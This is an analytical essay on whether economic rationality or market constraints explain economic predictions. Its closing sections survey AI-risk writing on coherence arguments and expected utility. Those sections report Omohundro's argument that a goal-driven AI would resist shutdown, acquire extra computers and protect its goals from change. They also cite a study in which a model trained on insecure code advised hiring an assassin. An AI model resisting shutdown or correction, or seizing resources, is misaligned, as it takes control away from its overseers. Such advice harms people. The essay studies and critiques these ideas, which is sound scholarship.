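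In 2003, Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren asked how far such learning would carry over to other settings, an effect they called a rationality spillover. According to Loomes and colleagues, people who had lost money in this way in a market for money bets also became more consistent about purely hypothetical bets, where there was no market and nobody could take money from them. Some of the hypothetical prizes were experiences, such as seeing a grizzly bear.

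This result supports the hope that competition in one part of life makes people rational in the rest, though the participants may have learned something narrower than consistency. The training mainly lowered the price they put on the long shot. A rule of thumb such as "don't pay much for unlikely prizes" would have had that effect, and would have removed most reversals even in someone who had never thought about whether her preferences were consistent. Whether training carries over in this way is also a question for AI systems, when a developer trains a system on one set of tasks and companies use it for others.

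A later experiment by Cherry and Shogren makes this explanation more plausible. After similar training, people also tended to value unlikely prizes less when they had no second bet to compare them with. That may have corrected an earlier overestimate, but consistency alone does not require it. The experiment also showed that people could learn from hypothetical examples of money pumps, without losing any money.

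Loomes and colleagues doubt that many people get such clear lessons outside a laboratory. The participants lost money within minutes of giving the answer that caused the loss, and could see why. Consumers rarely experience anything like this except in confidence tricks, and they usually protect themselves from those with simple rules, such as ignoring unexpected offers at the door.

### What repeated markets can teach

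Plott's discovered preference hypothesis offers a more optimistic account of ordinary markets. He proposes that people have consistent preferences but may not know how to act on them in an unfamiliar situation. With practice, feedback and a reason to care, they find out what they want, and the anomalies fade. If he is right, people are at their least rational when they answer a questionnaire, and economic theory should describe experienced buyers and sellers much better.

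To test this idea, Loomes and colleagues first worked out which mistakes would leave a trader in a market worse off. Suppose three people bid for a mug, and the highest bidder wins it and pays the second-highest bid. Ann values the mug at £6 but bids £10. Bob values it at £8 and bids £8. Carl values it at £3 but bids £5. Ann wins, pays £8 and regrets it, so next time she bids £6. Bob then wins and pays £6, which is less than the mug is worth to him. Carl is still bidding £2 too much, but he never buys anything, so he has no reason to change.

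The price is now what it would be if everyone had bid what the mug was worth to them, although Carl still doesn't bid that way. This makes Friedman's claim that markets can behave as if their members were rational more precise, and limits it to the trades that the market tests. Carl's mistake hasn't been corrected, so anyone predicting his behaviour in another auction, where a bid of £5 might win, would have to account for it.

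Early experiments seemed to support Plott. In one by James Cox and Grether, people priced bets in repeated auctions. They showed the usual reversals in the first round, but by the fifth their mistakes were no longer mainly in one direction. Some people still contradicted themselves, but errors in both directions can cancel in an average.

The improvement may have another cause. In these auctions several people offered to sell a bet, and the price was the second-lowest amount anyone asked for, which is lower than most sellers' asking prices. If people simply move their own prices towards the last one they saw, most asking prices will fall. Prices for long shots can fall the furthest, because the large prize allows a wide range of guesses. Reversals would then become less common even if nobody had discovered their true preferences. Cox and Grether's participants did adjust their prices in this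 way.

The rules of an auction can change how practice affects people's bids. People usually demand more to give up a coffee mug than they would pay to get one, by more than standard theory can explain. Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Thaler ran repeated mug auctions with ten people in each. When the second-best bid set the price, buyers offered more over time and sellers asked for less, so the gap shrank. When the ninth-best bid set the price, buyers offered less and sellers asked for more. If repetition had been revealing what the mugs were worth to people, bids should have moved towards the same values in both auctions.

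Loomes and colleagues designed auctions to separate learning from this tendency to follow the price. The gap between buying and selling prices still shrank with repetition, so that part of the evidence for Plott held up. But preference reversals did not fade, even among the people whose bids set the market price and whose errors the market should therefore have been best at correcting.

### Experienced traders and the limits of feedback

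John List's studies of people who trade sports cards suggest a similar division outside the laboratory. In 2003 he reported that the gap between buying and selling prices was smallest among the most experienced traders. Some may have learned to stop overvaluing what they owned, while others may have become regular traders because they had never been reluctant to part with their cards. The comparison alone therefore doesn't show how much experience teaches.

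Experience did not make the dealers rational about everything. In an earlier study, List found that professional dealers could value a set of cards less when it included some extra, inferior ones. A dealer could throw the extra cards away, so including them should never lower the set's value. Other researchers have found that anchoring persists in repeated markets. The evidence that practice reduces the gap between buying and selling prices is much stronger than the evidence that it makes people consistent in general.

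Some of this unevenness may come from differences in feedback. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people learn from experience only when they get prompt, clear results, as a billiard player does after each shot. A trader who asks too much for a card sees the buyer walk away, and can ask the next buyer for less. A manager who buys another company may wait years for the result, and may never face a similar decision again.

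## The case that rules and constraints do the predicting

An economic prediction can come true because people have little room to do anything else. Someone with a fixed amount to spend can afford less of a product when its price goes up, whether she plans her shopping carefully or picks items at random. An economist who predicts that she will buy less will probably be right, but will have learned little about how she decides.

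Building on this observation, some economists and philosophers take a third position, that much of the rational model's success comes from the rules and limits people act under. They can therefore accept both the psychologists' evidence that people make systematic errors and that markets often behave as the model predicts. If they are right, the model should predict less well where people have more freedom.

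### Shopping at random

Becker (1962), in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*, set out to derive the law of demand (people buy less of something when its price rises) without assuming that people are rational. Suppose a thousand shoppers each have £100 to spend on bags of apples and loaves of bread, which cost £1 each. Every shopper divides her money between the two at random, with all splits equally likely. On average, they spend £50 on apples and buy 50 bags. If the price of apples doubles to £2, they still spend £50 on average, but it buys only 25 bags.

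The splits need not be equally likely. A shopper with income I who spends a share α of it on a good with price p buys αI/p units. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, shows that average purchases follow the same formula, with the average share in place of α, however the individual shares vary. If the average share is above zero, average purchases fall when the price rises. The formula also describes a rational consumer with a standard utility function who spends a fixed share of her income on each good. Average purchases alone therefore can't distinguish random shoppers from such rational consumers.

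The random shoppers would buy fewer apples even if the higher price had not made them poorer. Economists remove this effect by imagining that each shopper receives enough extra money to afford the old average basket of 50 bags and 50 loaves, which now costs £150. With £150 to divide at random, the shoppers spend an average of £75 on apples and buy an average of 37.5 bags, down from 50.

Becker also considered households that keep buying the same things until they can no longer afford to. Suppose these households also have £150. One that used to buy 20 bags of apples and 80 loaves now needs only £120, so it can carry on. One that used to buy 80 bags and 20 loaves would now need £180, and even if it gave up bread, it could afford only 75 bags. The price rise forces the heaviest buyers of apples to buy fewer, so average apple purchases fall.

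His firms, like Alchian's survivors, can do anything except lose money indefinitely. Suppose a farm's cost per tonne of wheat rises in proportion to its output, from £100 at 100 tonnes to £200 at 200 tonnes. At a price of £200 a tonne, a farm can grow up to 200 tonnes without making a loss, so farms that choose at random within that limit grow 100 tonnes on average. At £300, the limit is 300 tonnes and the average is 150. Profit-maximising farms would also grow 100 tonnes at £200 and 150 at £300. But at £200 each would make £10,000, while the random farms would average about £6,700. An economist who assumed that the random farms maximised profit would predict their average output exactly but overestimate their average profit by half.

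Becker meant to defend standard economics. If markets behave the same way whether or not people are rational, critics have less reason to object when economists assume rationality. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2018) draws the opposite conclusion in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)*. He argues that a successful prediction gives economists no reason to rely on an assumption elsewhere if the prediction did not need that assumption. Economists rely on the rationality assumption when they judge whether a policy makes people better off, because they infer what people want from what they buy. If people shopped at random, their purchases would not show what they want. Shalizi also points out that budgets and bankruptcy are social institutions, so a society with different institutions might need a different economics.

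### What a budget cannot explain

Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recounts the economist Israel Kirzner's 1962 reply to Becker. Kirzner thought Becker had not got rid of rationality, because Becker's shoppers simply accept the prices they find, and somebody has to set and change those prices. If apples are rotting on the shelves, their price will fall only when a seller notices and decides to cut it.

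Budgets also cannot explain how people respond to costs they have to foresee. Marcus Shera, writing for Econlib, gives the example of a pedestrian with $5 in his wallet who meets a mugger. The mugger would rather not shoot, but will if the pedestrian keeps walking. A pedestrian who thinks ahead opens his wallet. One who chooses at random is as likely to keep walking as he would be on an empty street, because the threat has not taken either option away. Becker later applied economics to families and other subjects outside the market, where many of the costs are of this kind, so his random shoppers give those applications little support.

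### Traders who bid at random

Becker's argument covered simple purchases at a given price. Gode and Sunder (1993) ran computer simulations of a double auction, in which the traders set the prices themselves. Buyers can bid and sellers can make offers at any time, and a trade takes place when a bid and an offer meet. Each buyer has a value for the item and each seller has a cost, and a trade creates a gain equal to the difference. The market's efficiency is the share of the largest possible total gain that the traders achieve.

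Gode and Sunder replaced the human traders with "zero-intelligence" programs that made bids and offers at random. In one version, the programs could choose any price in the permitted range, even one that would lose them money. In the other, buyers could bid only between zero and what the good was worth to them, and sellers could offer only between their cost and an upper limit. This restriction alone raised efficiency to close to 100 per cent. The restricted programs did about as well as the human traders, who were graduate business students.

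A small invented market shows why the restriction helps so much. Three buyers value an item at £10, £8 and £4, and three sellers have costs of £2, £5 and £9. The total gain is largest, at £11, if the £10 and £8 buyers trade with the £2 and £5 sellers and the others stay out. Without the restriction, the programs may keep trading until everyone has traded. The total gain is then £6 whoever trades with whom, because the buyers' values add up to £22 and the sellers' costs to £16.

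Under the restriction, the £4 buyer can still take a cheap item that another buyer values more, but it seldom does. If the three buyers each make one random bid, the £4 buyer's bid is the highest only one time in 15. The traders with the most to gain usually deal first without trying to, because the auction matches high bids with low offers.

Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of these auctions came largely from the auctions' structure, regardless of the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning. In *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient* (1997), they traced this efficiency to rules that an outsider can observe, provided that traders follow them.

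Some critics deny that the restriction is a rule of the market. A shop can stop a customer from spending money she doesn't have, but an auctioneer doesn't know what an item is worth to a bidder. Ann, who bid £10 for a mug she valued at £6, would have broken the restriction without breaking any rule of her auction. A trader who never makes a losing deal is already a little rational, so the simulations are better evidence that a little rationality is enough than that none is needed.

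The result is also sensitive to details of the auction. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reports a replication in which the result depended crucially on an assumption about the trading procedure that earlier researchers had not noticed. We would expect this if the rules matter more than the traders' reasoning, but it means that a forecaster has to know the rules in detail.

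### Efficient trades at the wrong price

The random traders did worse at finding the price that economic theory predicts. In *Zero is Not Enough* (1997), Cliff and Bruten showed that the traders' average price can be far from the theoretical one when supply responds to price much more sharply than demand does, or the reverse. They could predict the size of the gap from the probabilities of the random bids and offers.

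In an extreme case, ten sellers each have one item with a cost of £5, and five buyers each value an item at £10. In theory the price will be £5, since sellers without a customer will undercut the others until nobody makes a profit. Random sellers don't undercut anyone and ask for anything from £5 upwards, so items sell for between £5 and £10, and the average price is above £5. The market can still be perfectly efficient, because every sale creates a gain of £5 whoever makes it. An economist who checked only its efficiency would therefore not find out that his price forecast was wrong.

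Cliff and Bruten then designed programs that adapted their bids and offers to the market. These programs reached the theoretical price as well as high efficiency. They were still far simpler than the ideal agent of expected utility theory, so a modest ability to adjust was enough to reach that price.

Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, accepts that traders' intelligence affects some market outcomes and not others. He thinks such simulations can help explain why some markets of imperfect people come close to the predictions of utility maximisation while others depart from them systematically. A good record of predicting one outcome, such as efficiency, is therefore weak evidence about predictions of another, such as price.

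### Firms, parties and peasants

In a 1994 article, the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn proposed a general account of where rational choice theory works. Protevi (2016), in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*, explains that most philosophers take the theory to be about psychology, so that a person's beliefs and desires explain her choice. Satz and Ferejohn thought the theory didn't require this reading. When an agent's position leaves it few choices, a social scientist can work out its interests from that position alone.

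Satz and Ferejohn gave three examples. A firm in a competitive market has to make money, whatever its managers' motives. Political parties, which compete for office, are much more predictable than individual voters. Peasants living on the edge of starvation, whom James Scott studied, avoid risk because a bad harvest could kill them. In each case, other people could take over the same positions and the pattern would continue. Satz and Ferejohn concluded that the theory is "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained".

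The baker from the pricing dispute shows how scarcity can make a person predictable. If her rent rises to £200 a day, she can break even only at her best price, £3 a loaf. Anyone who knows her costs and customers can then predict what she will charge if she stays in business, without knowing how she thinks. If her rent is only £150, she can survive at any price from £2 to £4.

If a thousand such bakers in separate villages each paid £150 and chose a price at random within those limits, they would charge £3 on average. The rational model would then predict the average price well but most individual bakers' prices badly.

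Consumers usually have even more freedom than the baker. A budget limits how much a shopper can spend, but she can fill her basket in countless ways and shop again next week whatever she chose. Becker's result holds for consumers because it concerns only the average response to a price. A budget is much less help in predicting what a particular shopper will buy or whether her choices will be consistent. Satz and Ferejohn's account therefore suits firms in competitive markets better than it suits consumers or voters.

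Satz and Ferejohn warned against inferring human psychology from cases in which the situation decided the outcome, though they did not deny that people have beliefs and desires. A visitor who watched Scott's peasants might conclude that they were timid by nature and then be surprised when the same people gambled after a few good harvests. The philosopher Andy Clark argues in *Economic Reason* that people reason through a series of quick adaptive responses that depend heavily on the structures around them, which would make such mistakes likely.

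*Rational choice theory and social explanation* (Ferejohn, 2002) discusses Philip Pettit's argument that a genuine causal explanation of an action has to follow how the person actually deliberated. Satz and Ferejohn could reply that the baker with a rent of £200 might reach a price of £3 by calculation, habit or luck, and that an account of her reasoning would not explain why any surviving baker would charge the same. That reply is much weaker once her rent falls to £150, because her reasoning then affects the price.

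### When an agent gains discretion

If constraints produce the theory's successes, the theory should start to fail when an agent gains discretion. At a rent of £100, the baker can survive at any price between about £1.59 and £4.41, so the fact that she charged £3 when the rent was £200 is no evidence that she will charge £3 now. The same would apply to a firm that has driven out its rivals. It would also apply to an AI model working where nobody scores it, if the scoring rules used in training act as constraints. In a later reply to critics of rational choice theory, Ferejohn and Satz still hoped for a unified social science but allowed that the same causal mechanism might govern action only within certain kinds of choice.

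On the opposing view, a more capable agent becomes more rational as its options widen. Tight constraints help a careless agent because they leave little room for mistakes, but a capable agent can avoid the mistakes on its own. A pedestrian who foresees the mugger's response will open his wallet without a budget forcing him to. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people the combined gambles already added up, everyone chose the better combination. An agent that always added them up itself would not need that help, and extra options would then give it more ways to get what it wants.

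The evidence that experience brings people closer to the rational ideal is mixed. Experienced sports-card traders showed a smaller gap between buying and selling prices, but physicians were as easily swayed as patients by the wording of a medical choice. These studies compare people by experience rather than ability, and an agent that could calculate far better than any physician might behave differently. A fairer test would give agents of very different ability the same wide range of options and see whether the more capable ones came closer to the ideal.

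Even if they did, a forecaster would still know less once the constraints loosened. At a rent of £200, the baker has to pursue profit to stay open, so the forecaster knows her goal as well as her price. At £150, a perfectly coherent baker might charge £2 because she wants her neighbours to eat well, or £4 because she would rather bake 50 loaves than 100. Expected utility theory permits both. To predict her price, the forecaster has to find out what she wants, and he can no longer infer that from her rent.

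## How writers on AI risk use and dispute the economic precedent

Several writers on AI risk argue that a capable enough AI would move towards the economist's ideal agent even if nothing around it forced it to, because inconsistent choices waste resources. They therefore expect an AI with more freedom to be easier to predict, whereas it should be harder to predict if prediction depends mostly on constraints. Their critics dispute almost every step of the argument, and some doubt that its conclusion would help anyone predict what such an AI would do.

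### Self-improvement in place of competition

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008) about systems that pursue a goal, predict the effects of their actions and can rewrite their own software. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It would drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever improving its position by its own standards. Its preferences alone are enough to cause the loss, even if no dealer trades with it.

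Omohundro thought that competition also pushes firms and species towards rational behaviour, because rivals look for each other's irrationalities to exploit. But rivals penalise only the flaws they are currently exploiting, while a self-improving AI could inspect its own design for flaws that nobody had yet used against it. It would have a reason to remove every one, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", and at the limit it would maximise expected utility. In this account, the AI removes its own irrationalities more thoroughly than Alchian's markets remove them from a population of firms.

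Omohundro then worked out how such an agent would behave, using the example of a robot that values only winning at chess. The robot cannot win while it is switched off, so it would resist anyone who tried to unplug it. Extra computers would help it win, so it would try to acquire them. It would win fewer games if someone changed its goals, so it would protect its utility function. Omohundro expected almost any sufficiently powerful system to behave in these ways unless its designers took care to prevent it.

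This reasoning seems to apply to any intelligent agent, including people. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's paper, infers that he must believe either that superintelligent machines would have different motives from many people, or that people who became superintelligent would develop the same drives. The critique allows that this is plausible but finds no real evidence for it in his paper.

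The condition about resources also matters, because Omohundro himself wrote in his slides for *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011) that full rationality takes too many resources and that real systems are irrational, though not arbitrarily so. He described these systems as shaped by something else for a purpose, as economies shape corporations to make profits and AI researchers shape AI systems to behave well. On this later view, a forecaster needs to know who or what shaped a system and for what purpose, as well as the theory of the ideal agent.

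### Machines built to be rational

Designers might also make machines rational on purpose. *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (Parkes and Wellman, 2015) describes AI as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory. If researchers succeed, or come close, economists' theories about how to design markets and other systems of rules may suit machines better than people. Parkes told Harvard's engineering school that AI and economics already share a language of utility, probability and reasoning about others.

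The mug auction shows why they might be right. When the winner pays the second-highest bid, no bidder can do better than to bid what the mug is worth to her. Ann had to lose money before she stopped overbidding, but a programmer who understands the auction can write a program that never overbids.

That program behaves rationally because its programmer knew the right answer and could write it down. Parkes and Wellman's case is therefore strongest for software with a stated objective in a market with clear rules, and weaker for a language model, for which nobody writes down a utility function.

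### Yudkowsky's relative efficiency

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, has borrowed a different idea from economics, the efficient-market hypothesis. It holds that the price of a heavily traded share already reflects what traders know, so hardly anyone can reliably predict where the price will go next. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to his and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains this with an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he likes Super Mario. If nobody in finance had heard of the game and the shares cost a dollar, the first fund to find out would buy them and push up the price. The price would therefore already reflect the game's appeal by the time the uncle thought of buying.

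Yudkowsky generalised this from prices to minds. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, defines an agent as efficient relative to you, in some domain, if you cannot predict its errors in advance. The definition has one part for beliefs and another for actions:

- **Epistemic efficiency:** you cannot tell in which direction its estimates will be wrong.
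- **Instrumental efficiency:** by its own preferences, its strategy is always at least as good as the best one you can think of.

An efficient agent can still be wrong, but you can't predict how. Very advanced aliens might misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but you have no reason to expect them to guess 10 per cent too low because they forgot how light hydrogen is, since they can think of that too. When the chess champion Magnus Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, an ordinary player should ask what she has missed. Carlsen is efficient relative to her but not relative to the best chess programs. A player only slightly better than her would still make blunders she could recognise.

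A forecaster can use this to rule out some predictions. Suppose someone predicts that an AI built to make as many paperclips as possible will follow a certain plan, but the forecaster can see another plan that would make more. If the AI is efficient relative to the forecaster, the prediction is probably wrong. The forecaster has to know what the AI is trying to achieve, but the AI doesn't have to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory in every possible situation.

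Yudkowsky draws only a limited precedent from economics. He points out on Arbital that market prices do not choose between strategies. Nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a market that would design a nuclear reactor no human could improve on. He also denies that corporations are efficient. A company's share price often jumps when it sacks its chief executive, because traders had known for years that he was a bad choice but could not profit by correcting the mistake. His precedent is therefore the short-run price of a heavily traded asset, and economists have found lasting mispricings even in such prices.

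The analogy also leaves out the reason prices are hard to beat, which is that traders profit by correcting errors in them. A single AI has no such traders inside it. Yudkowsky relies instead on the idea that a superintelligence could follow any line of thought a person could. One commenter on Arbital tried to turn this into a proof, arguing that a superintelligence would correct any bias it knew about and would, by definition, be better than people at predicting its own remaining errors, so people could never predict an error it had left in place. The conclusion follows, but defining superintelligence this way already assumes most of it.

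Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, questioned on the same page whether efficiency matters much. He had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that depended on it, and he thought the safety problem was much the same for a system that was smarter than people in only some ways. He thought that assuming an AI was smarter in every way would even make the problem easier. He also thought that people reason better about AI by imagining an idealised corporation than an idealised human, though neither comparison is very good. A reply beneath his comment defended efficiency as a plausible result of enough cognitive power, but conceded that writers often assume it when their conclusions need much less. If Christiano is right, the first dangerous systems may still make errors that people can predict, and forecasters could not use relative efficiency to rule those errors out.

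### What has the theory predicted?

In a written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked how far economists' successful predictions support expected utility theory. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence, because evolution had trained people to run around the savannah, yet they had also gone to the Moon. He believed that a simple pattern, weighing how much you want an outcome by how likely it is, could carry over to a very different setting.

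Ngo wanted examples of successful predictions that the theory had made in advance. Yudkowsky answered that its predictions are so familiar that nobody gives it credit for them. For example, it predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, he will look for another. Ngo still thought that a theory that makes strong claims about machines nobody can yet test should also make new predictions about things people can test, as the theory of evolution has. Yudkowsky said he would love to have such predictions, but he saw only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and people had already observed the results of both.

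Yudkowsky's examples give little reason to prefer expected utility theory to its rivals. Someone whose choices fit prospect theory will also look for a way round a regulation, and so will many of Becker's households when they can no longer afford their usual basket of goods. The people who ran the Apollo programme presumably shared the inconsistencies that Allais found in Savage and MacCrimmon found in business executives. They still landed astronauts on the Moon, which suggests that an agent can achieve a great deal without being fully coherent.

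When the debate was published, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, offered a prediction of the kind Ngo wanted. Bacteria can often turn one chemical into another and back again, using energy each time. If a cell ran both reactions at once, it would burn energy and end up where it started, just as someone with circular preferences in a money pump pays for a series of trades and ends up with what they had at the start. Wentworth predicted that at any given time an observer could assign a value to every chemical in the cell, including its energy carriers, such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose products are worth less than its inputs.

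Suppose each conversion between chemicals A and B uses one unit of energy, worth 1. If the cell turns A into B, B must be worth at least 1 more than A, and if it also turns B into A, A must be worth at least 1 more than B. No values satisfy both conditions, so a cell that kept running both reactions would contradict the prediction. Wentworth sketched a similar test for stored resources such as fat, whose current value should be a weighted average of their value in the environments the organism may face later.

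Wentworth allowed for exceptions, because cells sometimes burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly. Another participant complained that such exceptions could be used to explain away any result. Wentworth replied that if biologists investigated an apparent waste of energy and found that it had no use, this would count heavily against the theory. His prediction is therefore testable, but he had not seen any results. Even if it held, it would mainly be evidence about organisms that natural selection has refined over an immense number of generations.

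Ngo remained worried that expected utility theory was well defined only in artificial cases. He found being asked how it was wrong about AI a little like being asked how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy, where money also "flows". Yudkowsky thought Ngo was treating mathematics as if it were an empirical theory such as Newton's theory of gravity. He suggested asking instead how anyone knows that a real system ends up close to the abstraction, which is much the same test Simon had proposed for the assumptions of economic theories. To answer that question for AI, Yudkowsky needs evidence about how AI systems are made.

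### Are there any coherence theorems?

Bales restates the argument from Omohundro and Yudkowsky as three premises: anyone who violates an axiom of expected utility theory is open to a money pump, advanced AI will not be open to money pumps, and knowing that an AI maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do. He rejects all three but tries to keep part of each.

The claim about money pumps fails for the continuity axiom, as Gustafsson's work showed, and Bales adds that an advanced AI might have good reason to violate it. A system designed to reduce suffering might treat infinite suffering as infinitely bad, and so pay a fixed price to avoid even the tiniest chance of it. A swindler who promised infinite benefits for £100 would still struggle to cheat this system, because it would consider whether he was lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere. The failure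 of continuity only partly weakens the argument, because decision theorists have models that work without the axiom, and a forecaster can keep it as a simplifying assumption.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a more damaging objection in 2023. Writers on AI risk had often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent must either maximise expected utility or follow a strategy that is worse by its own standards. Thornley examined the cited theorems and argued that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, connects the four axioms with expected utility and has nothing to do with exploitation. Money-pump arguments are supposed to show that agents who violate the axioms can be exploited, but they rest on further assumptions that could be false.

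Thornley's main target was completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it choose the egg. If it still has no preference, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness forbids. A dealer could try to exploit the gap by offering to swap the agent's egg for the album, and then the album for the egg less a dollar. An agent that accepted both offers would be a dollar worse off.

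Thornley's agent avoids this by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it refuses the egg less a dollar and keeps the album. It never has to act against its preferences, since it did not prefer the reduced egg to the album. If this works, agents with incomplete preferences can avoid the money pump. It would also undermine Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms, because they assume completeness.

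A commenter replied with a small theorem of the kind Thornley had said did not exist: if an agent can always name the sum it would pay to move from one state of the world to another, and nobody can pump money from it, then it cannot have circular preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that ruling out cycles is not enough to show that the agent maximises expected utility. The commenter agreed that an agent with a price for every move already has complete preferences, but thought it unfair to expect a plain-English summary to list every assumption. By the end they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

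Bales suspects that the money pump argument for completeness succeeds for his purpose, which is only to find out whether an AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility. He takes Thornley to be asking whether an AI will actually make decisions by maximising it. He does not develop the point, so the status of completeness remains open.

### Costs and benefits of being coherent

Even a flawless money pump argument would not show that advanced AI will avoid being pumped. The case for expecting AI to avoid it is that developers will put enormous effort into making AI competent, replace weaker systems with stronger ones, and use AI to improve the next generation. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this effort should remove the weakness. Bales thinks this case is better than Omohundro's, which depends on AI systems modifying themselves, because Bales is unsure whether they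 will.

He tests it against company boards, which face strong commercial pressure but often decide by majority vote. Suppose three directors are choosing a site for a factory:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Wales | Kent | Essex |
| Bob | Kent | Essex | Wales |
| Carol | Essex | Wales | Kent |

Each director's preferences are consistent, but the board prefers Kent to Essex, Essex to Wales, and Wales to Kent, each by two votes to one. Someone who controlled the agenda could have the board vote to switch from one option to the next until it returned to the first. Companies still use majority votes, presumably because this seldom happens or voting has other advantages. Democracies can also lose something by reversing their policies when governments change, but they have survived.

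Greater intelligence may make consistency harder. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. An agent that notices more differences between outcomes has more preferences that can conflict.

He then weighs the benefits of coherence against the effort of achieving it. A weakness that nobody exploits does no harm, and a swindler could cheat even a perfectly coherent AI by lying to it, threatening it or knowing more about the stock market. Developers might protect the AI better by improving its financial knowledge than by making it satisfy the axioms. Because computing power is limited, an AI could also only approximate the ideal in complicated settings.

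Making preferences consistent has another drawback for Omohundro's self-improving AI. If an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, it has to reverse or remove one of these preferences to build a consistent successor. If it gives the successor a preference for A over C, the successor will give up resources to swap C for A, which the original AI considers a change for the worse. Judged by its own preferences, the original may do better to pass on the inconsistency.

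Bales judges that the drawbacks of complete coherence probably outweigh the benefits, though he does not calculate either. He admits that his judgement could change if adversaries obtained an AI's source code, because they could then study its preferences far more closely than a dealer can study a person's. He still expects pressure towards coherence, strongest in situations that an AI meets often and where others are likely to exploit it. An AI might therefore look coherent in most of its dealings with people while remaining inconsistent elsewhere.

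AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, describes a similar pressure and what it would take for an agent to respond to it. The agent has to be able to detect its inconsistency and change its preferences, and the likely loss has to be large enough to justify the effort. The agent also has to see the loss as a reason to change. An agent with circular preferences has paid for a series of swaps, each of which it considered an improvement, so it could conclude that the money was well spent. Grace thinks the pressure is real but may often be too weak to matter. Whether training applies stronger pressure is a separate, empirical question.

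### A theory that fits any behaviour

In 2018 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that even if an AI maximised expected utility, this alone would not rule out any behaviour. Bales illustrates the problem with an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. The agent could be maximising utility if having a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three was worth threepence to it, even though it appears to be the victim of a money pump. Even a robot that only twitches on the floor maximises a utility function that ranks those twitches above everything else.

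Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming what people or firms want, such as profit in the baker's case. When writers on AI risk cite economists' success with rational models, they are relying on predictions that included such an assumption, and someone has to supply one for an AI too.

Grace suggests that an AI's starting point partly determines which preferences it will have as it becomes more consistent. A system that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen is more likely to settle on a rate of about twelve than to develop an unrelated wish, such as riding dolphins. It will also stop wasting balls on trades that undo each other, just as a company wastes less when it stops rotating between three chief executives with different plans. On this view, an AI that starts with ordinary aims will tend to pursue them more effectively as it becomes coherent, and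 will look more goal-directed.

Bales proposes looking for evidence about which utility functions AIs are likely to have, either by studying current training methods or by arguing that capable agents will tend to have simple goals. Even a simple goal could give an AI a use for almost unlimited resources, for example if it valued every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many. That would restore Omohundro's prediction about the chess robot, but the prediction would then depend mostly on the evidence about the robot's goals. Bales wonders whether researchers would learn more by studying those goals directly, and recommends using expected utility theory as one model among several.

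### AI systems as textbook agents

Language models have made the question practical for economists, who could replace people with them in existing economic models. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, acknowledge the appeal of this substitution. Developers build AI systems by optimisation, and several experiments have found language models choosing as expected utility theory predicts, as might be expected of models trained on economics textbooks. Where they depart from the theory, some make the same mistakes as people.

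Hadfield and Koh think it would be a mistake to treat AI models as textbook agents. There is too little evidence about whether the models' preferences are stable or how they revise their beliefs, and findings about one generation may not hold for the next. In their own example, the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33 per cent better than guessing on tests of strategic reasoning, but developers have since released much more capable systems.

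Newer models do not remove their more basic concern, that an AI can optimise for something without anyone knowing what it is. They compare a developer's reward to an employment contract, which can never cover every situation. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to write code with security flaws. The model also suggested that a user who was having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin. A forecaster who knew only what the researchers had rewarded would probably not have predicted that advice.

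Markets could magnify small differences between people and machines. Suppose shoppers let AI systems buy things for them, and the systems sometimes misjudge what the shoppers want. Prices will still reflect people's wants if each shopper has little influence on the market and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But if millions of shoppers use the same model and it favours one online marketplace, the mistakes will all favour that marketplace instead of averaging out.

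## Whether selection removes agents that depart from the ideal

Even if people's mistakes do not average out, competition might remove the people who make them. Friedman expected badly run firms to lose resources until the survivors behaved like profit-maximisers, and other economists made the same argument about traders who misjudge prices. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, examined what this would require. A firm's behaviour has to persist long enough for its profits or losses to build up. Profitable firms have to grow, because a profitable firm that stays small does not displace its competitors. Conditions also have to stay stable, because otherwise this year's most profitable method may lose money next year.

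Each condition can fail for the baker who adds £1 to her full cost. If she changes her method every month, one month's losses are little help in predicting the next month's. If a rival with better prices is content with one small shop, he will never take many of her customers. And if her rent keeps moving between £100 and £150, her method costs her nothing half the time, because it happens to give the best price when the rent is £100.

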